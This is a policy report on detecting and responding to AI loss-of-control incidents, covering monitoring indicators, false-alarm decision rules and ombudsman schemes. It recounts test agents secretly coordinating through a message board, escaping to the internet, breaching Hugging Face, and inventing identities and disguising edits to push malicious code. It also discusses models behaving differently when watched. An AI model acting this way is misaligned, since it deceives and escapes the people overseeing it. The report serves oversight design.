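Zhang and colleagues explain that the law behind this, the Emergency Response Law, divides the authorities' work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

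Zhang and colleagues note that China's current rules mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for a catastrophe is still underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous abilities at set intervals and to commit in advance to safety measures if a model crosses a threshold. This would strengthen the monitoring phase, but regulators would still rely on tests run by the developers. Monitoring what customers type into a public chatbot would also reveal little about an unreleased model.

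### Twelve traces that outsiders could look for

Bollinger and colleagues asked how much a monitoring body could learn without help from labs. They reviewed research on intelligence and cybersecurity and interviewed 14 unnamed experts. They considered two threats. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources. In the other, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately, but the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. Their example of the second is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

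From this work the team drew up 12 observable traces and rated each for how feasible it is to detect and how much it would reveal:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI disobeys or manipulates its user | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
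| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings that show an organisation's use of AI drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
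| Information about suppliers' security | Medium | Medium |
| An agent's statistical habits, such as the cloud providers it usually chooses | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual patterns of decision-making | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

Only two of the 12 are rated high on both counts. In the imagined example at the start of this report, a hosting technician noticed a customer who answered within seconds at any hour. That sign belongs in the last row, and it helped only because the monitors already had an unexplained bill.

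The experts were most confident about network traffic. Advanced models need a lot of computing power for every answer, and a few cloud companies supply most of it, so an agent that relies on such a model has to keep contacting one of them. But monitoring bodies would need agreements with the cloud companies that can see this traffic. Outsiders also see much less of an agent that runs entirely on its owner's machines.

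Bollinger and colleagues call detection from public sources only "partially feasible" and concede that it cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most useful records belong to private companies. They had not tested their methods on real cases, because in their view there had been no confirmed ones.

They published on 23 June 2026, about three weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The incident supports their view that monitors need private records. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI was running for its own tests, so no customer could have published a conversation with it. The agents left files in public places, including on Hugging Face, but the companies' accounts don't mention an independent monitor finding them.

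### Counting what users publish

The Loss of Control Observatory already looks for the first trace in the table. It is run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and searches for AI conversations that users have shared publicly. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) explain that they wanted evidence from real use because models may behave in tests in ways they never would elsewhere.

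Between October 2025 and March 2026, the team collected more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, about one for every 260 transcripts. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9 times from the first month to the last. According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, the Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds the Observatory.

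These counts show that such behaviour also occurs outside laboratories, and they come from a source that no AI company controls. They are weaker evidence of how fast the problem is growing, because more people use agents every month and users share surprising conversations more readily than dull ones. The news about Hugging Face may also have led people to look for similar behaviour in late July and post what they found. Monitors would learn more from the number of incidents per million conversations, but they would need figures from the companies to calculate it.

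Bollinger and colleagues recommend the Observatory's method as one of their top three priorities. Shaffer Shane, who helped develop the method, advised them on the paper, so their endorsement is not fully independent.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

The events that led to the intrusion began in May, when agents that OpenAI was training started leaving notes for each other on a server meant to supply software. One of the first read: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and answered, and the server became a message board. OpenAI's accounts show that people had several chances to foresee the intrusion.

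| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage were unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
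| 5 July | The server had failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |
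| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had left | It contacted Hugging Face and connected the two cases |

Hugging Face was the first to recognise the intrusion as an attack, and it credits AI-assisted detection in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The main intrusion began on a Saturday, so the company's weekend cover may have been weaker before the change. Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

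Early reports suggested that OpenAI took about a week after the escape to realise its own test was responsible, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. OpenAI's later account implies a longer delay. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, 12 days before OpenAI connected the escape to its test, and an internal team had seen similar behaviour eight weeks before. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

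### Who noticed the malicious code

The agent that invented identities to get malicious code approved was running in one of AISI's own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

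The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and staff ended every run within an hour. Someone outside AISI had probably noticed sooner. When that person publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so it must still have been running. The person had good reason to suspect an attack but could hardly have guessed that it came from a British government test.

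AISI's staff found the problem through general security monitoring, because they had no system for watching the test as it ran. They also admit they were too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. AISI is one of the most capable testing bodies in the world, so this is good evidence that testing models and monitoring them are separate jobs.

Anthropic learned of three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations only by looking for them. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started reviewing old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three by the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

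### What a monitoring body could have added

Some of the six indicators above were chosen with these incidents in mind, so testing them on the incidents would be unfair. The February list is a fairer test because it came out five months earlier. Its manipulation category includes coordination between AI systems that gets around human control, and its category for unauthorised acquisition of resources includes gaining higher permissions.

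On 27 June a monitor with that list would have recognised the message board as a match. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a test, but the monitor could just have asked why agents that were supposed to work separately were talking to each other. Finding the answer might have uncovered the May sighting. By 5 July the agents had gained control of the server. This second match would have been a strong reason to keep the tests closed until somebody understood both matches.

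This still assumes that the monitor would have picked out the right alert. A large lab's security staff may see hundreds of alerts a month, most of them harmless. The monitor would also have needed to learn of an internal alert that OpenAI had no evident duty to report. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, might have passed it on.

By 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact but did not know that they were dealing with the same agents. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The companies have not said when Hugging Face found the name, but a monitoring body that received technical details from both could have compared them as soon as Hugging Face found it. This would have been too late to help Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended on 13 July, but it might have helped OpenAI, where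 agents took over an internal research cluster on 19 July.

A monitoring body might have helped most by passing news between testing organisations. By 24 July Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests and knew that its models had attacked real organisations. The next day Mythos 5 began its unauthorised actions in AISI's test. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, and neither its posts nor AISI's summary mentions an earlier private warning. If a monitoring body had told every testing organisation on 24 July what Anthropic had found, AISI might have paused its test. Or it might have carried on, because it had given its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic had done so by mistake.

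The weekly council proposed in the Oman Observer would ask what is "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the latest signals. But OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and had finished their intrusion into Hugging Face by 13 July, so the whole incident could have fallen between two meetings. The council would also need a duty officer who can call the labs on any day.

Monitors could also look for conditions that make an incident likely, before any agent misbehaves. The Institute for Security and Technology found three that all the summer's incidents shared: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A monitoring body could keep a register of planned tests and ask for live supervision of each. The register should include every test with reduced safeguards, and the lab should have to show that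 the environment is sealed before the test begins. If the register covered only tests with known internet access, OpenAI and Anthropic would have left theirs off, because OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated, and Anthropic and its partner did not know that theirs was connected.

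## False alarms, missed signals and when to act

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a security alert was no reason to stop a test. The advice looks careless in hindsight, but staff who stopped work for every harmless alert would get little done. A monitoring body has a worse version of this problem, because the dangers it looks for are so rare that even if it is very good, most of its alarms will be false.

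### Why most alarms are false

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a monitor reviews a lab's records every week, and a danger is present in one week out of 200. The monitor raises an alarm in 90% of dangerous weeks and 5% of safe ones. Of 4,000 weeks, 20 would be dangerous and 3,980 safe. The monitor would raise 18 true alarms and 199 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be true.

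The alarm is still very informative, because it raises the probability of danger from 0.5% to 8%, and a week without an alarm lowers it to 0.05%. False alarms outnumber true ones only because safe weeks are far more common than dangerous ones.

If a second team, just as accurate but using different records, checked every alarm, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 true alarms and only about 10 of the 199 false ones. About 62% of confirmed alarms would then be real. However, requiring confirmation would reduce the share of dangers caught from 90% to 81%, and the second check would take time.

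### When acting is worth the cost

Meteorologists have used a simple rule for such decisions since the 1950s. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains it with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help the shepherd boy, a response costs $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The villagers should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. A boy who followed this rule could be doing his job well even if nine out of ten of his alarms were false.

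The villagers save all their sheep if they respond, but a response to an AI danger might come too late or only partly work. According to Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, Murphy extended the rule in 1976 to cover responses that only reduce the loss. It needs four quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the danger is real, given the evidence so far.
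- **C** is the cost of acting.
- **L** is the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts.
- **r** is the share of that loss that acting would avert.

Someone who does nothing can expect to lose pL on average. Someone who acts pays C for certain and can still expect to lose p(1 − r)L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, so the rule is to act when

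p > C/(rL)

Suppose an escaped model would do $100 billion of damage, and the lab could take either of two steps, each of which would avert 10% of that damage, or $10 billion. Keeping a new model off the internet for a week costs $50 million, and shutting down several data centres for a month costs $2 billion. The first step is worthwhile if the probability of an escape is above 0.5% ($50 million / $10 billion), and the second if it is above 20% ($2 billion / $10 billion).

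| Evidence | Probability of danger | Take the $50 million step? | Take the $2 billion step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet week | 0.05% | No | No |
| One alarm | 8% | Yes | No |
| One alarm, which the second team does not confirm | 0.9% | Yes | No |
| One alarm, which the second team confirms | 62% | Yes | Yes |

The first alarm is enough to justify disconnecting the model, but the more disruptive step requires a confirmed alarm. In the third row, the model stays disconnected, even though staff would want to reconnect it as soon as the second team found nothing. The first alarm is still evidence, and the 0.9% probability is above the threshold. A third check that also found nothing would lower the probability to 0.1%, and the lab could then reconnect the model.

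### Whose costs, and how long to wait

The threshold for acting depends on who pays for the precaution and the damage. In the example, the lab bears the whole $50 million cost of keeping its model offline. But if paying $5 billion in damages would bankrupt it, it can lose no more than that, and its own threshold is 0.05/(0.1 × 5), or 10%. A lab that considered only its own finances would ignore the first alarm, although the public would be much better off if it acted.

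Monitors can have the opposite bias. In the decision model of *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), analysts have to weigh the losses that the leader they advise would face, instead of following their own preferences. If an alert had no downside, analysts would have every reason to issue one immediately and ignore the chance that it was false. A monitoring body that never has to consider the losses from a shutdown would probably recommend too many shutdowns.

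Engineers who monitor bridges face the same trade-off. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) sets the threshold where the cost of an unnecessary response equals the cost of the failure risk. A collapse usually costs far more than closing the road, so the warning comes while the risk is still low. The threshold holds only for the assumed costs, which differ between regions. For AI, choosing the costs is also partly political. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) looked at aviation, nuclear power and other industries and found no good general guidance on how to define a threshold. Regulators and companies still have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should matter, and what to do about uncertainty.

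The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but monitors can usually wait for more evidence. Waiting is risky if the danger grows in the meantime. Suppose the second check takes a month, and by then the model has made so many copies of itself that closing the data centres would avert only 3% of the damage. The threshold for the $2 billion step rises to 67%, so even a confirmed alarm, at 62%, no longer justifies it. Keeping the model offline during the check would prevent the copying, which is another reason to take the cheap step early.

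### Unknown odds and shared mistakes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one week in 200 is dangerous, and nobody knows the true figure for AI. Stix and colleagues, for example, chose not to estimate the likelihood of the loss-of-control scenarios they collected. With the same monitors but different base rates, the probabilities change a great deal:

| Share of weeks with a real danger | Probability after one alarm | Probability after a confirmed alarm |
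|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 94% |
| 1 in 200 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.9% | 14% |

In all three rows, the cheap step is worthwhile after one alarm, so people who disagree about the danger by a factor of 100 could still agree to keep the model offline for a week. They could not agree on the $2 billion step for the data centres, which is worthwhile after one alarm in the first row, after two in the second, and not even after two in the third.

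Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must show that the yearly chance of reactor core damage is below 1 in 10,000. AI companies had mostly promised to take loosely defined actions if they observed loosely defined conditions. But a precise limit would not help much until somebody could calculate the risk it applies to.

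More testing will not easily supply the missing numbers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much testers learn when a model passes every test. Suppose they think it equally likely that the model does something harmful once in 1,000 tries or once in 2,000. After 520 tests with no harm, they should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%, only slightly below the 50% they started with. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Clean results are much better evidence about common harms. If the possible rates are once in 100 tries and once in 200, 458 clean tests cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten.

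A confirmed alarm is also less likely to be real if both teams tend to make the same mistakes. For instance, they might read the same access records and both misinterpret accounts that a faulty backup program created. If the second team repeats half of the first team's false alarms, only 14% of confirmed alarms are real, and the lab should keep its data centres open. A monitoring body should therefore pay more for a second source of evidence than for a second team to review the same evidence.

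### Losses that nobody can recover from

The rule minimises the average loss, which suits a weather service that makes thousands of decisions and can recover from a bad one. It fits badly when one mistake could end everything. If the loss is humanity's permanent loss of control, any finite value for L is arbitrary, and an infinite value would justify any expense to avert even the slightest chance of disaster.

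One alternative is to limit the worst losses instead of the average loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) compares the two aims for a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Average loss is lowest when the forecaster gives a false alarm on 8% of safe days, while extreme monthly losses are lowest when the rate is 23%. A government that mainly fears ruin should therefore accept considerably more false alarms than one trying to minimise average loss, although the exact ratio would be different for AI. Stephenson assumes that the hazard is equally likely every day and that one day does not affect the next, but AI risk may change whenever a lab releases a model, and one incident can lead to another.

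Some responses to an alarm are also irreversible. A lab can restart a paused test the next day, but if it deletes a suspicious model, it may never find out whether the alarm was real. When two steps would avert about the same harm, the lab should usually choose the one it can undo.

### Models and companies that react

Unlike a storm, an AI model might behave differently when it is being watched. Suppose a model can recognise the monitor's checks and behaves well during them, so the monitor notices 10% of real dangers instead of 90%. A quiet week then lowers the probability of danger only from 0.5% to 0.47%. Officials would be just as reassured as before, because the monitor's reports would look the same.

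Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, all the results reflect that strategy, which limits how much any number of tests can reveal. Kaur also warns against judging a test by how often it provokes bad behaviour. A test that makes safe and dangerous models misbehave equally often cannot be used to tell them apart.

If every alarm leads to an expensive shutdown, a lab has a reason to keep fewer records or to run its riskiest tests out of monitors' sight. The number of alarms would then fall without improving safety. Starting with less expensive responses to an alarm reduces this incentive, as does having someone outside the lab hold records.

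### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers who look for dangerous asteroids constantly face false alarms. *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014) estimated from simulations that a single survey of the whole sky would turn up hundreds of false impactors a year among asteroids up to about 100 metres wide. Astronomers would need quick follow-up observations to rule them out.

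On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. A month later, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, had already agreed to issue a warning at that level for any asteroid more than about 10 metres across. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), issued on 29 January, put the chance at 1.3% and the size at 40 to 90 metres. An impact could have caused blast damage as far as 50 km away. According to the notice, the probability might reach a couple of tens of percent by April but would more likely drop below 1%.

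It was the network's first formal notification. According to the summary of IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), members decided on 4 February to issue another if the chance of impact rose above 10% (the agreed level for planning on the ground), fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid went out of view around April. A separate group that advises on space missions judged it too early to begin work on one. The chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was below 1% three days later. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave it as 0.004%.

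The estimated chance of impact normally rises and then suddenly falls for an asteroid that is going to miss. At first, astronomers knew only that in 2032 this asteroid would be somewhere along a long strip of space that included the Earth. Each measurement shortens the strip, so the Earth takes up a larger share of it until a measurement shows that the Earth is outside it. The January warning was not a mistake, because about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3% chance of impact will miss if the calculations are sound.

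The alarm ended quickly because astronomers made so many new measurements. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes precise observations almost every day until the end of January. When the asteroid grew too faint for smaller telescopes, some of the largest on Earth took over. Observers shared their schedules to avoid needless duplication but kept some overlap so that nobody had to rely on a single observatory. Three centres also calculated the orbit separately. Because they used the same pool of observations, their agreement was a good check on the software, but only the overlap between telescopes could expose a bad measurement.

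Astronomers can use the law of gravity to turn a few hundred observations of an asteroid into a probability of impact eight years ahead. Monitors of AI have no equivalent law. Two competent experts could read the same server records and put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 30%, and no further calculation would settle the disagreement. New evidence is also harder to get. Anyone with a good enough telescope can observe an asteroid, but a lab can refuse access to its records, and last month's test results may not apply to this month's model. Asteroid 2024 YR4 had an estimated 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon until observations in February 2026 ruled out an impact. NASA explained that the orbit had not changed and only the measurements had improved. With AI, the danger itself may change between measurements.

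An AI monitoring body would also have much less time. OpenAI's agents completed their intrusion into Hugging Face within five days of reaching the internet. The body could still copy IAWN's practice of agreeing on thresholds and next steps beforehand. Since it can't calculate when the risk passes 1%, it would have to tie the thresholds to events, such as an agent gaining administrator access that nobody gave it.

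### Do people stop listening?

The monitor in the invented example raises about 11 false alarms for every true one. If the false alarms made officials ignore the monitor, the true alarm would achieve nothing. Most of the research on this effect comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This is strong evidence that false alarms matter, although casualty figures cannot show what people were thinking when they heard the warning.

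Survey results are less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, even though they did not think false alarms were more common where they lived. Most earlier studies, including some of hurricanes and floods, had found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and also found none. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Repeated false alarms probably make some people less careful, but most do not stop responding.

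The effect may be stronger when the response is disruptive and the alarm is plainly a malfunction. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state. In July 2020 a work crew accidentally set off the siren, and residents who thought they were about to drown sat in traffic trying to leave. Seven more false alarms followed in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and eventually found nobody else there.

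Missed dangers can damage trust as well. In an experiment that Nautilus also describes, people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Compared with people who received accurate forecasts, those who received many false alarms spent less. People whose forecasts often missed bad seasons spent more, even after a forecast of safety, because they had stopped believing it.

One response to false-alarm fatigue is to warn only when the danger is more certain. Roulston and Smith show that if people's willingness to respond rises in step with the probability required for a warning, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution rises from almost zero to about 58%. This is close to the 60% that Britain's weather service was using for early warnings of severe weather. But when events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces losses by less than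 5%, because forecasters are hardly ever that sure. An AI monitoring body that waited for near-certainty would also rarely be sure enough to issue a warning.

Roulston and Smith would rather have forecasters publish the probability and let people decide whether to act. But people may be less willing to act on a probability than on an ordinary warning. Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas, and about 80% said they would take costly action after an ordinary tornado warning, although only about 30% of such warnings are correct. When the warning gave a probability of 25%, only 19% said they would. The questions were hypothetical, but a minister who hears "8%" might also do nothing, even though the $50 million step is worthwhile at 0.5%. The monitoring body should give the threshold for each step alongside the probability.

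Ministers and lab executives may also lose patience sooner than the public does, because there are few of them and they bear the consequences of each false alarm. David Elazar's colleagues discounted his warning in October 1973 after a single false alarm that May. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their warnings, which can reduce scepticism. A monitoring body could also agree with the lab that its duty officer can take the less disruptive step on a first alarm without asking anyone senior. If the hypothetical monitor took only confirmed alarms to a minister, it would do so about once every three years and would be right more often than not.

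## Ombudsmen and the reports of people who notice something wrong

Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who were citing The New York Times. The two employees saw the problem without a list of indicators and told people with the power to fix it. They seem to have lacked an ombudsman, someone outside management whose job is to investigate such reports and expect an answer.

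### The public investigator and the confidential listener

Sweden's constitution of 1809 created the first parliamentary ombudsman. The king already had an official who supervised judges and civil servants, and parliament wanted one of its own. Swedish ombudsmen can prosecute officials, though they rarely do. Denmark's ombudsman, who started work in 1955, relied on criticism and recommendations, and most countries that created ombudsmen after that followed the Danish model.

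A classical ombudsman takes complaints from the public about government bodies, demands the files, hears both sides and publishes a finding.

An organisational ombudsman works inside a company, university or agency and hears its staff in confidence. An engineer who thinks a test is unsafe might ask how to raise the matter without falling out with a manager. The ombudsman discusses the options and, with the engineer's consent, may talk to the manager, but does not decide who is right and keeps no formal case against anyone. Senior leaders hear only about general patterns, such as several teams feeling too rushed to check their work. The profession's standards allow an ombudsman to break confidentiality when there is an imminent risk of serious harm. At a frontier lab, the ombudsman might have to judge whether a rumour about an escaped model amounts to such a risk.

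One office cannot easily both investigate complaints and listen in confidence. An investigator has to put the complaint to the people it concerns, which often reveals who made it, while a confidential listener promises to do nothing without permission. A manager who has spoken frankly to the listener would also feel betrayed if the same person opened an investigation a month later. Under American law, telling certain officials about a problem can count as telling the company, which may then have a legal duty to act. Organisational ombudsmen therefore make clear that talking to them does not count as telling the company. A lab could have a confidential listener inside and an investigator outside, with the listener helping staff to approach the investigator if they choose to.

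### Channels that people confuse with ombudsmen

| Channel | What it does | Why it is not enough for AI warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Classical ombudsman | Investigates complaints and publishes findings | Usually covers only public bodies |
| Organisational ombudsman | Advises staff in confidence | Cannot investigate |
| Whistleblower law | Lets people sue an employer that punishes them for certain disclosures | May not require anyone to look into the disclosure |
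| Ethics hotline | Sends reports to the company's own legal or compliance staff | The company decides what happens next |
| Near-miss reporting | Collects accounts of mistakes, removes the names and looks for patterns | Does not settle individual cases |
| Future-generations commissioner | Comments on policies that affect people not yet born | Rarely hears about single events |

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known scheme for reporting near misses. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited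 pilots to report such mistakes, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

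AI labs could use a similar scheme, but anonymity would be much harder. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, whereas only a handful of people might know that agents at a certain lab had turned a software server into a message board. Removing the lab's name from such a report would do little to hide its source. The scheme's staff would often have to delay a warning until they had several similar reports, or make it vaguer by describing the weakness without saying what happened.

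### Three commissioners for future generations

A few countries have appointed officials to speak for people not yet born. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. Shoham could demand information from government bodies, comment on bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion before a vote. The power to ask for time mattered most, because a delay near the end of a parliamentary session can prevent a bill from passing. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it abolished the post in 2010. Members had objected to the commission's cost and its interference in their work.

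Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as commissioner for future generations in 2008. His office was much closer to a classical ombudsman, because it investigated environmental complaints from citizens and could take part in court cases. One of its disputes was over a straw-burning power plant planned near the vineyards of Tokaj. A new constitution, in force from 2012, merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. Fülöp's successors have been deputies in that office. They can speak publicly but rely on the chief commissioner to use most of the formal powers.

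Wales has kept its commissioner, a post created by a 2015 law and first filled in 2016. The commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term. Those bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way of meeting the same goal. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, but the first minister cited cost and environmental damage, so Howe's influence is hard to measure.

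Three cases are too few to settle whether weaker offices last longer. Israel fits that pattern, because the people whom the commissioner could delay could also abolish the post. Hungary fits less well, because the government was rewriting the whole constitution and merged the other specialist ombudsmen too. Still, the Israeli case is a clear warning against letting a lab or a ministry decide alone whether the office that investigates it should continue.

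### How American federal ombudsmen perform

Many US government agencies have ombudsmen, some for the public and some for staff. In 2016 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work, published a report on them. The researchers described offices that had resolved disputes cheaply and told leaders about problems early. Much of their evidence came from surveys and interviews with ombudsmen, who had an interest in describing their work favorably. Hardly anyone has compared similar agencies with and without an ombudsman, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

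The National Taxpayer Advocate, who helps people resolve problems with the US tax authority (the IRS), has one of the strongest ombudsman positions. Congress gave the advocate power to order some kinds of relief, such as the release of property the IRS has seized. The advocate reports to Congress, and the IRS cannot edit the reports but must respond formally to their recommendations within three months. The advocate's office handles over 200,000 cases in a typical recent year, easily enough to find patterns. An AI ombudsman might receive only a few hundred reports, so it would have to learn more from each.

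Other offices lost their independence or their staff. Robert Martin, an ombudsman at the Environmental Protection Agency, investigated complaints from people who lived near toxic waste sites. In 2001 Congress's auditors found that the division he was investigating controlled his budget and staff. The agency responded by moving the work to its inspector general. Martin believed the move would end the office's independence, and he resigned in 2002. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security told nearly all the staff of its immigration detention ombudsman that it was eliminating their jobs, although Congress had created the office by law five years before.

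### A contractor's report, from receipt to recommendation

Suppose a contractor works the night shift at a lab, checking the work of AI agents. For two weeks, the screen that shows what the agents are doing has been blank from midnight to six. A supervisor tells the contractor to approve the work anyway. The contractor contacts an AI ombudsman, whose office is set up by law outside the lab.

The office should accept reports from anyone, including contractors, outside evaluators and members of the public, and should not ask for proof. The blog post *Galactic Institutions* describes the ombudsman as a channel for people who think a person or a system is behaving oddly but cannot show why. Accepting such a report commits the office to very little. If a contractor reports that a screen was off, for example, a member of staff only has to write down what the contractor saw, when, and who else could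 have seen it. Staff separately record the contractor's guess that somebody switched it off deliberately.

Next the office decides how urgent the report is. If agents may be running unsupervised that night, its duty officer should call the lab at once. Otherwise the office has time to protect the contractor. Only two people work that shift, so a question about blank screens at night would give the contractor away. The office instead asks for three months of records showing when monitoring was working on all the lab's test systems. The lab needs longer to answer this request, but it doesn't single anyone out.

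The records show that a software update broke the monitor and that the automatic alert went to an employee who had left. Nobody did anything sinister, but the agents had run unsupervised for 14 nights. The ombudsman tells the supervisor what the records show and asks for an explanation before writing anything about the instruction to approve the work. In the final recommendation, the ombudsman asks the lab to review the logs from those 14 nights, send alerts to a team instead of one person, and pause night runs whenever the monitor fails. The recommendation names an executive who must reply within ten working days. The ombudsman sends the monitoring body a copy without the contractor's details and tells the contractor the outcome.

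The ombudsman's work depends on a legal right to see the lab's records. If access were voluntary, a lab with something to hide could refuse it and say that its monitoring was working.

### What California's law protects

The closest existing arrangement is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. They need "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, and can take it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious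 injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

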